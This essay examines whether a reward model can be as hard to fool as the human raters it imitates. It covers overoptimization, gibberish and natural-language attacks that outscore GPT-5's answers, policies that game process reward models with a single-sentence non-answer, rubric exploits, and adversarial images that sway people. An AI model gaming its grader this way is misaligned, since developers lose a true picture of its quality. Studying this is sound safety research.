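# Whether a reward model can be no more exploitable than the human raters it imitates

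## The claim, and what it means for a judge to be exploitable

A reward model is a neural network that predicts how human raters would score an AI system's output. Developers use it in place of the raters because training takes far more scores than people could supply. They then train another system to produce whatever the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, and the system being trained tends to learn to produce outputs that the model overrates. Some researchers consider this tolerable as long as the reward model is no easier to fool than the people whose judgments it predicts.

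We need experiments to find out whether any actual reward model is at least as hard to fool as its human raters. A short calculation can partly answer whether one could be harder to fool than its raters, even though it learned what counts as good only from them. Both questions need a definition of "hard to fool" that applies to people and networks alike.

### How raters' judgments become a training signal

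Training of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with raters, people who judge what an AI system produces. In the most common form, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Other kinds of feedback include numerical scores and demonstrations of the task, but Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that people generally do poorly when they train a system by giving it numerical rewards directly.

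The developer then fits the reward model to the comparisons. The network takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, R. The usual fit assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one point means about 73% of raters would choose A, and a gap of three points means about 95% would. Fitting adjusts the network until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score would not change the predictions.

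The last component is the policy, the AI system that people will eventually use. The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the kinds of output that scored well. This cycle repeats many times, mostly without a rater watching, which saves the raters' time. Leike and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can take weeks of real-time play to master an Atari game, and that a person could not practically give feedback on every step. In their design, raters keep supplying new judgments while the policy trains. A developer can also freeze the reward model and train the policy against it.

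The weakness is easy to see when the reward model is frozen. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a new agent learned to play an Atari game from a frozen reward model. During training, the reward model's score rose while the actual game score fell sharply. Training past the point where the two scores diverge is called overoptimization. Developers often limit it with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy during training for moving its outputs away from those of the model it started from.

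A policy can exploit its judge without any wish to deceive. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that exploiting the judge is part of the training objective in RLHF, and that the "adversary" may be just the optimization algorithm. Leike and colleagues thought that an agent might learn to craft inputs that trick its reward model, but they noted that an agent in a game or a robot body cannot show the model any image it likes and has to bring about the misleading scene in its environment. A policy that writes text can trick its reward model more easily, because the reward model scores its output directly. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether developers can overcome such gaming in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

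The flaws that a policy finds this way are adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines them as responses that earn a high reward despite being low in quality and out of distribution, which means unlike the responses the reward model learned from. The out-of-distribution condition suits a study of networks but fits human raters poorly, since they can also overrate an answer that looks ordinary. To compare the two, we need a broader definition, in which an adversarial input is an output that a search finds and that a judge scores far above its real worth.

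### Three standards for a judge

The strictest standard for a judge is that it have no adversarial inputs. Hardly anything meets this standard. A program can play tic-tac-toe without exploitable flaws because the game is small enough to solve completely. For harder tasks, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system as of 2023 that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

The lower, human-level bar requires only that a reward model be no more exploitable than its raters, so a gullible model can pass if its raters are at least as gullible. A stricter standard, still short of perfection, would require the model to be less exploitable than its raters. The researcher Paul Christiano's proposal of security amplification has a similar aim.

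FAR.AI instead judges exploitability by its consequences. It would consider the problem solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to catastrophic effect, even if an attacker could still permanently trick a system into handing over 10% more in a trade. A judge could be no more exploitable than humans and still fail this test if humans turned out to be exploitable to catastrophic effect.

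The human-level bar appeals to people because every society relies on human judges, who can be exploited too. FAR.AI, which argues against trusting exploitable systems, concedes that some cult members have lost their possessions, their liberty and even their lives to manipulation, although humans evolved partly among other humans who were trying to manipulate them. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would probably corrupt anyone's judgment. If a judge were disqualified just because such inputs exist, every examiner, referee and court would be disqualified. The reward model also learned its idea of quality from the raters, so being as good as they are sounds like doing its job properly.

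This is a good argument against demanding a judge with no adversarial inputs, but a weaker one for accepting a judge as exploitable as a human. People's record as judges comes almost entirely from situations like that of a teacher marking essays. The teacher has a few dozen pupils, none of whom can hand in ten thousand versions of the same essay and keep the one with the best mark. The policy in RLHF can do something close to that for as long as the developer pays for the computing.

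Published opinions differ on whether a judge can meet this standard and whether meeting it would matter. FAR.AI argues that the evidence casts doubt on the hope that a system at or above human performance might learn representations as good as a person's and be no more open to attack than people are. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that human raters are a poor standard to begin with. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses, he argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", that a system which learned their feedback faithfully would learn the errors too, and that perfectly maximizing the result would be fatal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner calls robust grading unnecessary as well as extremely hard, and points out that an agent which cares only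 about the grade has a reason to search for inputs that the grader scores too highly. Others expect fresh ratings during training to correct the judge fast enough that its weakness at any one moment would matter little.

### Exploitability under a given search

Every judge can be fooled by something, so the useful quantity is how badly a given effort can fool it. Let J be any judge, a person or a network, and let V(x) be the true worth of an output x. Suppose that a search tries out n outputs, and that x* is the one among them to which J gives the highest score. The exploitability of J under that search is then

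E(J, n) = J(x*) − V(x*),

the amount by which the judge overrates its own top choice.

The number n matters even for a judge with no particular weakness. Suppose all outputs are equally good, and the judge's random, independent errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will overstate the truth by about 1.5 points among ten outputs, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million. The judge is equally accurate in each case, but choosing the highest score favors upward errors, and a larger search contains more of them.

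Actual judges can be much worse than this, because their errors cluster on similar outputs. A blind spot is a kind of output that a judge systematically misjudges, even when asked repeatedly. A search that enters a blind spot tends to stay there, because nearby outputs also score well.

The kind of access an attacker has to a judge matters as much as the amount of search. FAR.AI describes three kinds, using terms from computer security. An attacker with black-box access has only a general idea of how the judge works. Gray-box access lets the attacker submit outputs and see their scores. White-box access includes the network's weights and source code, which let the attacker calculate which small change to an output would raise its score fastest. A developer can give an attacker any of these kinds of access to a reward model. Nobody has white-box access to a human rater, and each query to a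 rater takes time and costs wages.

FAR.AI's work on the board game Go illustrates the difference. Researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but only about 3% against Leela Zero, a program it had not trained against. A Go player on the team then played the adversary's strategy by hand, adapted it over a few games of trial and error, and frequently beat Leela Zero. So Leela Zero had the weakness too, and the adversary rarely won because it had not adapted to this opponent.

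KataGo plays Go rather than judging outputs, so its win rates do not transfer to reward models. But the experiment shows that a system can be better than every human on ordinary inputs and still lose to an opponent with a fraction of its resources. A reward model's exploitability therefore cannot be inferred from its accuracy on a test set, and "as hard to fool as a person" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the attacker searches for exploits and what access it has.

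### Imitation error and rater error

Now put the two judges side by side. V(x) is again the true worth of an output, H(x) is the raters' judgment of it, and R(x) is the score from the reward model, all on one scale. The common scale is an idealization: comparisons fix only the gaps between scores, and no instrument measures V. Let H also stand for the average verdict that the raters would reach if someone asked them many times over, so that passing carelessness cancels out and the blind spots remain. Then for every output

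R(x) − V(x) = [R(x) − H(x)] + [H(x) − V(x)].

The two H terms cancel, so the equation holds for any values of R, H and V. R − H is the imitation error, the difference between the reward model's score and the score the raters would have given. H − V is the rater error, the difference between the raters' score and the output's actual value.

The two errors have different remedies. More comparisons, a larger network and better coverage of unusual outputs can all reduce imitation error. Leike and colleagues remark that with unlimited data from the right distribution and enough capacity, a network could learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table. But if the data consist of raters' verdicts, the table reproduces H, including every one of the raters' blind spots.

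Suppose a developer succeeds, so that R equals H on every output the search can reach. The same search run against either judge then gets the same scores, takes the same path and stops at the same output, which both judges overrate by the same amount. A perfect imitation is therefore exactly as exploitable as its raters under the same search. Leike and colleagues similarly note that even a perfect imitator of human behavior can only perform as well as its source, apart from what it gains by smoothing out human inconsistency. H already includes that gain because it is an average.

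Matching the raters on every reachable output is a strict condition. A reward model could match them on 999 outputs in a thousand, and a search for the highest score would still select the remaining one if the model overrated it enough. A small average imitation error therefore doesn't limit how exploitable the reward model can be.

R can do better than H by giving lower scores than H does to outputs that the raters overrate. The imitation error on those outputs is then negative and cancels some or all of the rater error. (R could also do better by luck, if it overrated a decent output enough to push a bad one out of first place.) The fitting procedure does not encourage these helpful departures, because it penalizes a wrong prediction of the raters' choice just as much when the prediction is closer to the truth.

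A small example covers all the cases. A policy answers a medical question, and the search finds three outputs: a sound answer, a polished but wrong answer, and a string of nonsense. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the last three columns show the scores from three different reward models.

| Output | True worth V | Raters H | R worse than H | R equal to H | R better than H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
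| Sound answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Polished wrong answer | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Nonsense string | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Top choice | – | wrong answer | nonsense | wrong answer | sound answer |
| Exploitability | – | 6 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The raters are swayed by the polish and overrate the wrong answer by 6 points. The exact copy does the same, and all 6 points are rater error. The worse model agrees with the raters about both real answers, but it gives the nonsense a 10 where any rater would give it 0, so its exploitability of 10 is all imitation error. The better model gives the wrong answer a 4, which is 5 points below the raters' score. This imitation error of −5 offsets most of the rater error of +6, so the model overrates the wrong answer by only 1 point, too little to rank it above the sound answer.

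If the search is too short to find the polished wrong answer, the raters' measured exploitability drops to 0, as does that of the exact copy, while the worse model's stays at 10. A light test can thus make a reward model look far more exploitable than people because the people have not been shown the output that would fool them.

The usual way to check a reward model is to count how often it ranks a pair of outputs as the raters do. The exact copy matches the raters on all three pairs here, the better model on two, and the worse model on one. The exact copy therefore scores highest, and the better model loses a point because it alone puts the sound answer first. A developer who can check only against the raters' verdicts would record the better model's 4 and the worse model's 10 as the same kind of mistake.

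## Gibberish that outscores good answers: current reward models against human readers

An experiment with summaries of Reddit posts showed how far a reward model can diverge from its own raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons from hired raters, fitted a reward model to them and trained a policy against it. After moderate training, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human-written summaries. But when the team trained policies harder against the same reward model, the scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

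R went up and H went down, so the imitation error grew. We can see this without knowing a summary's true worth, because the reward model mispredicted the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. Those choices were noisy, though. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. That noise could explain inconsistent scores for two decent summaries, but it could hardly explain why the model gave its highest scores to summaries people dislike.

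### A network in place of the raters

Human comparisons cost too much for anyone to trace this decline in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Because the large model's score counted as the truth, the simulated rater is right by definition (H equals V), and all the exploitability the experiment can measure is imitation error.

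Gao and colleagues searched in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score, which is the search in the definition of E(J, n). Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Under both, the true score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the search has moved from the policy's usual output (it is the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for). The constants α and β differ from one reward model to the next: α reflects what the search gains at the start, and β how fast exploitation eats the gain. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d).

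In best-of-n sampling, d grows slowly with n because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. A thousand samples give a d of about 2.4, and sixty thousand give only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve and the reward model adds independent bell-curve noise with the same variance. Choosing high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so every two extra points of score bring one extra point of quality, and quality never falls as the score rises. Because the true score did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise must break these assumptions or something besides noise was at work. Blind spots in the reward model would cause such a fall.

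In the simulation, reward models did better when they were larger or had more data, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. Adding a KL penalty had no benefit over stopping the training earlier, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on their settings.

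In all of this work, one network imitates another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, but GPT-4 was the judge there too. The rise and fall is well supported, but how steep the fall is when people are the judges remains largely unmeasured.

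### Nonsense against a top-ranked reward model

Reward models have improved since then, at least by the usual measure. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and a reward model does well by scoring the chosen answer higher. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that ranked first on the benchmark's successor, RewardBench 2.

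Their attacker was a language model that received only scores from its target, which amounts to gray-box access. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, like a policy in RLHF, but without a KL penalty. A fixed scrambling step turned whatever the attacker wrote into meaningless text before the target scored it, so the search could reach strings that no language model would normally produce. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of scrambling and repeated the experiment on a sister model built on Qwen instead of Llama. They tested each attack on 100 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and compared each answer's score with that of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

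| Text that the reward model scored | Llama-based model, mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model, mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish from the search, first scrambling | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish from the search, second scrambling | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

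On a prompt asking for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a string of repeated programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages scored 43.75. On average, the second kind of gibberish beat GPT-5 by 26 points on the Llama-based model. If the usual formula applies, a gap that large predicts that almost nobody would choose GPT-5's answer.

The Llama-based reward model scored the strings in the random-token row below zero, and none of them beat GPT-5. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the reward model gives erratic or high scores to anything unlike its training data. It scores typical gibberish correctly, and gives high scores only to particular patterns that the search found but that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. A developer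 therefore could not discover the fault by testing the model on just any nonsense.

The training results support this reading. Before the attacker had learned anything, text put through the second scrambling averaged −18.15, and about 1% of it beat GPT-5. The scrambling stayed the same throughout, so the whole rise to 100% came from learning from the scores. This is an extreme case of the dependence on n in the definition of exploitability, since the same judge looks safe after a few hundred random strings but completely exploitable after a long search.

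Zhang and colleagues also truncated the gibberish from the first scrambling and scored the shortened versions. At 1,792 tokens the average score was about 7, well below that of GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens it jumped above 30. A person who had read the first 1,792 tokens would hardly change their mind after reading 256 more tokens of gibberish.

### What a benchmark rank leaves out

A reward model's rank is based on how well it compares plausible answers, so the rank is weak evidence of how it scores gibberish. The rank can also overstate how well the model handles ordinary text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the items of the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, putting spaces around punctuation marks, adding typing errors, and replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets.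 They did not search for changes that would fool a particular model.

When Wu and colleagues altered the benchmark's items, all ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from random guessing. In the original mathematics items, every correct solution presents its final answer in a box and every wrong one presents it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, apparently because it had relied partly on the box. The models' ranking also changed, and the most accurate of the seven conventional reward models lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

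Wu and colleagues did not measure how people perform on the altered items. Lookalike letters would obviously not affect human raters, who cannot see the change, and Wu and colleagues cite research on how well people read through typing errors. Other alterations would be hard for people. One shifts every letter of the prompt thirteen places along the alphabet, so a rater without a decoder could not tell what the question was. The average loss over all 28 alterations is therefore a poor measure of the gap between reward models and people, and the invisible changes are better evidence.

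Training can reduce this brittleness. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, which also made it more robust to alterations other than paraphrasing. On the hardest conversational items, alterations then lowered accuracy by an average of 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6, but accuracy on the unaltered items also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

### What people made of the attacks

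Zhang and colleagues did not show their gibberish to human readers. They state that people can recognize it as gibberish, and the examples they print make that hard to doubt. Readers would surely not rank these strings above GPT-5's answers.

Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker to write natural-language answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored low. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, then compared the adversarial answers with ordinary ones on 50 samples for each attack method. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial answer and the annotators preferred the ordinary one. The success rate was 100% on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The last figure is just below the "over 80%" in the paper's introduction, but the difference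 is small relative to the standard error of almost six points.

Each model had a different, crude weakness. The first gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. In one case, an AI judge was a poor substitute for the human annotators: Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, while people had confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues note that adversarial answers may also fool AI judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports errors by automated safety judges, which are models that classify outputs as harmful or harmless. People reviewed several thousand outputs that one such judge had flagged during simulated attacks and found most of them harmless.

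These experiments searched only for the reward model's mistakes and then showed people the results, so they don't establish that reward models are more exploitable than people. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a second reward model often resists them too, though it may be just as exploitable by other attacks. A fair test would run an equally long search for the human raters' mistakes and compare the worst results, which might well include persuasive wrong answers that do more harm than nonsense.

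Nobody has run that search at the scale of the attacks on networks, probably because people score answers too slowly. Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker on 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, so a single pass requires 80,000 scores. At one minute per answer, a person would need more than 1,300 hours.

The attacks do show a large imitation error. People do not rank answers without punctuation above good ones, and a reward model that copied them faithfully would not either. For the raters to be as exploitable as the Llama-based model, a search would have to find worthless outputs that they preferred to GPT-5's answer on practically every prompt. That seems very unlikely, so on present evidence, current reward models are probably much more exploitable than the raters they imitate.

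### Retraining on the attacks

A developer who has found adversarial inputs can add them to the training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 adversarial answers with ordinary ones and marked the ordinary answers as better. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the enlarged data. They needed no human labels, because the attack succeeded so often that they could assume the adversarial answer was worse. Then they attacked the new model and repeated the procedure. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

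Policies trained against the retrained reward models also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before their quality declined. In the simulated setting, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025), a different method of retraining on failures found by search also made a reward model more robust, with little loss of usefulness in training.

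These results suggest that the crude failures are not permanent. However, Bukharin and colleagues retrained only reward models with 8 billion parameters, although they had attacked models with up to 340 billion, and they used AI judges rather than people to assess the resulting policies.

The failure of the attack after two rounds is harder to interpret, because a reward model trained on one attacker's outputs has learned what that attacker tends to find. The attacker wrote natural language, so its failure doesn't show whether the reward model would resist gibberish like that of Zhang and colleagues, who name retraining on their gibberish as future work. With more than about 1,000 of the attacker's examples, the resulting policies got worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too alike.

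The attack has a second limit, which they acknowledge. It relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any answer that both overrate. Two models that learned from similar raters will tend to agree where those raters go wrong, so the attack can find imitation error but has almost no way of finding rater error. In the earlier medical example, it would find the nonsense string but miss the polished wrong answer. Two rounds of retraining could at best change the column "R worse than H" to "R equal to H".

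### A judge that withstood one attack and fell to another

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a reward model is robust. They studied process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of the finished answer. They used mathematics problems, which have definite right answers, so they could measure true worth directly.

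In the mildest test, rephrasing a solution or padding it with words changed the scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the vast majority of cases, so these models seem largely free of the bias toward length and style that researchers had found in earlier reward models. They were less reliable at judging logic. When Tiwari and colleagues added an invented assumption to the reasoning, the score fell by an average of 0.78 with a process reward model from the Qwen family but only 0.15 with one from Skywork.

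Next they took problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and used white-box access to search for a short string of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, the score from the smallest model, Skywork's with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The two larger models, with 7 billion parameters each, were mostly unaffected. Skywork's score rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell slightly. From this test alone, a developer might have concluded that the Qwen model was robust.

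Finally, they trained a small policy on AIME problems by reinforcement learning, with the process reward model's scores as the only reward. With the Qwen model, the policy reached a perfect score within 100 training steps while solving none of the problems. It had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would now solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model checks for wrong steps, and an answer without any steps contains none. The white-box search had missed this because it could only add tokens to an existing solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out.

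With the small Skywork model as judge, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning, and its scores climbed above 0.8 while its accuracy never passed 4%. To test how much the score depended on wording, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.47, while the untrained policy had scored 0.25. So 0.17 of the 0.39 points gained, or 43%, depended on wording alone. Scores held steady in the first test, however, probably because ordinary solutions don't use the particular phrases that a policy learns when it is trained to raise its score.

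The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its score with correct answers. A stronger policy might also have become more accurate. But no competent marker would give full marks to a sentence that only introduces a solution.

### Whose judgments the models had learned

A reward model that disagrees with people has failed to imitate them only if it learned from their judgments. Several of these models did so only partly, if at all. The developers of the Skywork model that Zhang and colleagues attacked credit "human-AI synergy" for its preference data in the title of their paper, which implies that AI helped label or select the data. The process reward models predict whether a step is right or a solution will succeed, not what a rater would prefer. Some of the errors may therefore be copied from an AI labeler, and others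 may come from a training goal that was never meant to capture human preferences.

This makes the gibberish results weaker evidence about models that imitate human raters in general. A reward model trained only on human labels might have fewer such flaws, but there is little reason to expect that. The 2020 summarization reward model learned only from comparisons made by hired people, and it still came to favor summaries that people disliked.

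Leaving out human ratings doesn't remove the problem. Some developers have one language model write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and another grade answers by it. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics from eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on 150 tasks that press for a conclusion the evidence cannot support. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric from Claude Sonnet gave full credit on that point for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. An attacker gave this answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents allow no estimate scored 36.

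Across all tasks, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics for the best model and 26% for the worst. Those percentages depend on another AI model, which classifies answers as honest or dishonest. On 45 of the harder tasks, Qin and colleagues changed only the setup of this checker, keeping the rubrics, attacks and scores fixed, and the measured exploitation rate went from 33% to 76%.

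## Image classifiers and human vision: can a learned judge err only where people err?

Nobody has run the same long search against a reward model and its raters, but vision researchers have come close with image classifiers. An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture to a category such as "dog" or "ship". It learns from pictures that people have labeled, so it predicts a human judgment, as a reward model does. If training could remove every error that people don't share, the classifier would meet the human-level bar.

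Ordinary classifiers are far from erring only where people err. An attacker with white-box access can shift all the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network confidently gives it another label. Calling this an error assumes that a small enough change does not alter what the picture shows, so the original label is still correct. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) state this assumption openly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. It gives researchers a value for V, the true answer, without anyone having to look at the altered picture.

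The main defense, adversarial training, relies on the same assumption. For each training picture, the procedure searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, usually in about ten steps. It then trains the network to give the altered picture its original label. Networks trained this way resist small changes much better, and they are also useful for finding changes that affect people.

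### Attacks on networks that also sway people

Elsayed and colleagues made perturbations (small changes to a picture) that fooled ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than they did when the same perturbation was flipped upside down. Flipping it kept its strength but broke its alignment with the picture. In another test the picture showed neither category, and people were more likely than chance to choose the one that the perturbation targeted. The pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

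Other researchers disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels that networks give to adversarial images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found only weak agreement, which dropped to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answer options. People who must pick from a short list can match the network's label by guessing from a superficial feature such as color.

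Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much weaker perturbations. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed toward a different category, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. When pixel values changed by at most 2 levels out of 255, participants made the predicted choice in 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations made the predicted choice in 85.3%.

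The human effect is reliable, because the experiment had almost 400 participants, but it is tiny. Participants also judged which of two pictures looked slightly more like a cat, not what either picture showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. People and networks thus respond to some of the same faint patterns, but at these strengths the patterns rarely make people misclassify a picture.

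### Perceptual wormholes

Attacks had much larger effects when they started from a network that had undergone adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary classifier with three that they had trained to withstand perturbations of size 1, 3 and 10. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the summed squares of its changes to an image's 150,528 color values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. By this measure, two photographs in their dataset are typically about 130 apart, and no two images can be more than 388 apart.

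They then attacked all four networks with perturbations of up to 30, less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. A perturbation of 30 spread evenly across the image would change every color value by about 20 levels out of 255. People can notice a change of this size, but random perturbations this large do not change which object they report seeing.

Participants recruited online saw each picture for a fifth of a second and picked one of nine animal categories. With perturbations of size 30 made for the network trained at size 3, about 90% of their answers did not name the original animal. Random guessing would miss it 89% of the time, so participants identified the original animal about as well as chance. Perturbations made for the ordinary network had little effect on people.

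Gaziv and colleagues also used perturbations to steer people toward a particular category, which people then picked 60% of the time, against a chance rate of about 11%. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The term "wormholes" refers to these short routes from one perceived category to a very different one.

The short list of answers is less of a problem here than in the earlier studies. A participant who still saw a dog could have answered "dog", so guessing cannot explain why the original category disappeared from the answers. Guessing may have inflated some of the other figures, however. Targeted perturbations that started from pure noise succeeded 70% of the time, but the pictures were often unconvincing for some categories, and participants could not answer "none of these".

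The disruption was about the same whether people saw a picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on an extremely brief glance. But a rater can spend much longer than 800 milliseconds on an answer.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a network under roughly equal conditions. Nobody can calculate an attack directly on the human visual system, so they tested both people and a second network on perturbations made for a first network. The two networks had the same design and training but different random starting points. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted the second network.

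A factor of two is small compared with the gap for ordinary networks, but the comparison probably understates how sensitive people are to the attack. The second network was closely related to the one under attack, while the human visual system was not, so the attack probably lost more of its strength on people. Gaziv and colleagues describe their estimates of human sensitivity as lower bounds.

### How far the best classifiers are from people

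In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated how accurately people label attacked images. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and let the attack change each color value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Their best network labeled 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly under attack. Three members of the team then labeled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have labeled all the others correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

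That figure favors people, since the attack searched for the network's mistakes and not theirs. It also rests on only three people, all researchers who knew the subject well. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for such tests, and found a best score of 75.28% on the same task, about 15 points below the human estimate and less than 2 points above the network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 models in the survey date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaderboard shows no newer record.

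Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. The leading robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifier manages 99.5%. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on paraphrases also lost accuracy on unaltered items.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether people could recognize the 2,629 pictures the network got wrong. They counted a picture as recognizable if one person had labeled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four labelers (three people and GPT-4) had been correct. By this test 1,902 of the pictures, or 72%, were recognizable, so most of the errors were the network's own. In about 280 of the remaining 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

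Researchers disagree about what the shared errors are. To Gaziv and colleagues, a perturbed picture of a dog that people report as a bird shows a weakness in human perception. Bartoldson and colleagues call such pictures "invalid" and want to remove them from the test, arguing that the original label no longer fits. A person who answers "bird" is wrong if V is what stood in front of the camera, but right if V is what the picture now shows, in which case the attack has simply produced a picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem. They were confident that they had fooled people because the same people could see the right answer given more time, and they warned that fooling people without a time limit would require a better standard of truth than human labels.

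All these tests start from a photograph and stay near it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*) instead started from random noise and changed it step by step, without limiting the total change, until a network was more than 90% confident that the image belonged to a chosen category. Even with a network that scored 71% under the standard attack, most of the resulting images still looked like noise to a person. Only a few categories, such as horse, dog and deer, produced recognizable animals.

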